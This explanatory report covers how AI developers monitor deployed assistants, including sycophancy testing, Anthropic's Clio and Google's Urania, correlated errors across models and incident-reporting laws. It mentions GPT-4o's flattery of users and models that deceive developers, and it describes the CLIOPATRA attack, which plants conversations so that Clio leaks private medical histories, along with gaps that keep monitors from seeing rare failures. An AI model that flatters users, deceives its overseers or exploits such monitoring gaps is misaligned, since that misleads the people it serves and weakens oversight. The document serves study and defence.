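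OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is the testers' judgement. It planned to let volunteers try some updates earlier, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also acknowledged that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before. Flattery does more harm when someone wants personal advice than when they want a birthday poem, so this change in use had made an old fault more serious.

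### Studying conversations that nobody reads

Because satisfied users don't complain, developers also have to look for problems that nobody reports. Reading conversations would intrude on users' privacy, because people tell assistants about their illnesses, marriages and employers' secrets. No staff could keep up with a billion messages a day, either.

Anthropic has language models do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how its system works:

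1. A model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. The system discards any cluster that comes from too few conversations or accounts.
4. Another model writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. A final check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

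Analysts using Clio see the clusters and their sizes but not the conversations. In a test with almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, a developer processing 100 million conversations a day would spend about $49,000 a day, so cost is not the main obstacle.

When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate possible misuse, it relaxes the privacy rules by dropping the minimum cluster size and the final check, and it lets a few authorised staff trace the results to accounts. This is how it found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic also ran Clio after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, because its testers could not foresee everything people would do with the new ability.

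Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is poorly suited to finding rare failures. If a fault affects one conversation in a million, a sample of a million will contain about one example, which is too few to form a cluster. Grouping by topic can also hide more common faults. Suppose the assistant recommended an overdose in one painkiller conversation in 1,000. Clio might put all 1,000 in a cluster called "advice on painkiller doses", which would look ordinary. An analyst could find the dangerous conversation by having a model check the dose in every one, but would have to suspect the fault first.

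Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent, establish what a user intends, or show what people do after a conversation ends. It also leaves out some business customers, including those whose agreements forbid Anthropic from retaining their data. A hospital with such an agreement would have to monitor its own triage aid.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in spring 2026 let three outside research groups each use it to study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic (2026) reports that a poorly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The groups had practised on WildChat, the public collection, where they could check the results. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories when the groups used them on conversations from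 Claude's users.

The privacy protection also has weaknesses. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations that caused its models to reveal another user's details. Knowing the target's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted conversations, all of which were invented for the test. The attack succeeded less often when Clio was processing more conversations. Auditors from Imperial College London, commissioned by Anthropic, could not identify any users in the data from the 2026 pilot. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the auditors did not consider an attacker who knows about a study in advance and plants conversations in it.

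Google has developed a stricter method. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published results would be almost equally likely if any one conversation were missing. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

chance of a result with the conversation ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without it

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. It kept ε at or below 0.04, so no single conversation could change the chance of any result by more than about 4%.

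The same guarantee limits what such a system can reveal about safety. If ten of the 2.1 million conversations contained a dangerous answer, together they could raise the chance of any particular warning by a factor of at most e^(10 × 0.04), or about 1.5. Because the method hides each person's conversation, it also hides failures that affect only a few people. Developers who want to find rare failures will therefore need a less private way to examine conversations, with strict rules about who may use it.

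### Testing the repair

After finding a fault, a developer can change the system instructions, add a filter, restore an older version or train the model further. Any of these can cause other failures. An instruction never to mention doses would prevent overdoses but leave the parent of a feverish toddler without help. Restoring an older version brings back faults that later updates had fixed. Further training can change the model's answers on unrelated subjects, as training for warmth did.

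Developers need to test changes both separately and together, as OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o update. Ten changes can be combined in 1,023 ways, counting each change alone. Testing each change alone and then all ten together covers 11 of these combinations. That may be enough if the developer releases only the full set and the final tests measure the right things. But if the full set fails, the developer may have to test many more combinations to find the cause.

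After a repair, the developer needs another 300,000 answers without an overdose to show that the assistant still meets the painkiller claim. If it released a new version every week, it would have to grade 15.6 million answers a year for that one claim. The developer should also repeat the questions that exposed the fault, ask new ones, and rerun the broad tests that the old version passed.

The absence of new reports is weak evidence that a repair worked. If the developer tries the repaired version on 1% of traffic, where the old fault would have produced an average of one report every ten days, there is about a 25% chance of two weeks without a report even if the repair did nothing.

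### The same mistake in many places

A repair to a shared model can reach every product that uses it, but so can a fault. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use triage aids, and each aid has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given month. If the hospitals use separate models whose faults are independent, about ten hospitals will have a fault each month, and their neighbours can take some of the patients. If they all use one model, the average number of faults is the same, but the faults happen together. Most months will have none, and about once every eight years all 1,000 hospitals will have a fault at the same time, leaving no unaffected neighbour to take patients.

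Buying models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, which large question sets usually contain, because good models would agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

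Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. All the firms were hiring for the same job, so some of those applicants may have been unsuited to it. But an applicant whom one model misjudged could not count on the other 19 firms to correct the mistake.

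*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events. This probably overstates how alike the models are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three, so even forecasters who guessed independently but stayed close to 50% would have highly correlated errors.

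*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also found that programs written by different models tend to fail on the same inputs, especially extreme ones such as the largest a program must accept. But stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors. Whether better models will fail more alike may depend on the task.

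A deployer that uses a second model to check the first can try to choose one that works differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models produce text by measuring how much better two models' answers compress together than separately. Pairs that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions. When groups of five models voted, groups chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. The improvement is small, and the measure has not been tried on agents.

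### Models that nobody can recall

All these repairs depend on the developer still controlling the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it can't make people install it and can't find out who is still using the old one. It can release the model in stages, for instance by offering it through its own service for a few months before publishing the weights, but it can't undo publication.

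Bengio and colleagues report in their 2025 update that people have modified many open-weight models to disable their safeguards or make them do harmful tasks. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release, but others have reversed this with further training on fewer than 100 examples. Removing the material from the data before the original training seems to have a longer-lasting effect.

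Open weights have advantages for safety. Outside researchers can examine the model, and a hospital can keep the version it tested instead of having to accept the provider's updates. A deployer running its own copy of a model would not have received the GPT-4o update. But that deployer also has to find out about faults and install fixes itself, and nobody can force a criminal to install them.

### Reporting incidents to governments

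By late 2026, developers of the most capable models had some legal duties to report serious failures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights, if either causes death or injury. Another firm, Goodwin (2025), also lists a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The report can be brief, with the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved a model in internal use.

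The definition is narrow. The sycophantic GPT-4o would almost certainly not have met it, and neither would a single overdose. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law also failed to cover a hack involving OpenAI. The law's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, blamed this gap on the veto of a stronger bill. In September the governor ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and in November his office announced next steps towards mandatory standards.

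The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and their remedies to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that providers that follow the code must keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, report incidents "without undue delay" and correct them. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. The Act also has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, which it defines by their use, but the EU has postponed the Act's main requirements for those systems until at least December 2027.

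The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a person's health, so an overdose could qualify if somebody traced it to the assistant. The doctor treating the patient would have to ask where the dose came from and then tell the developer.
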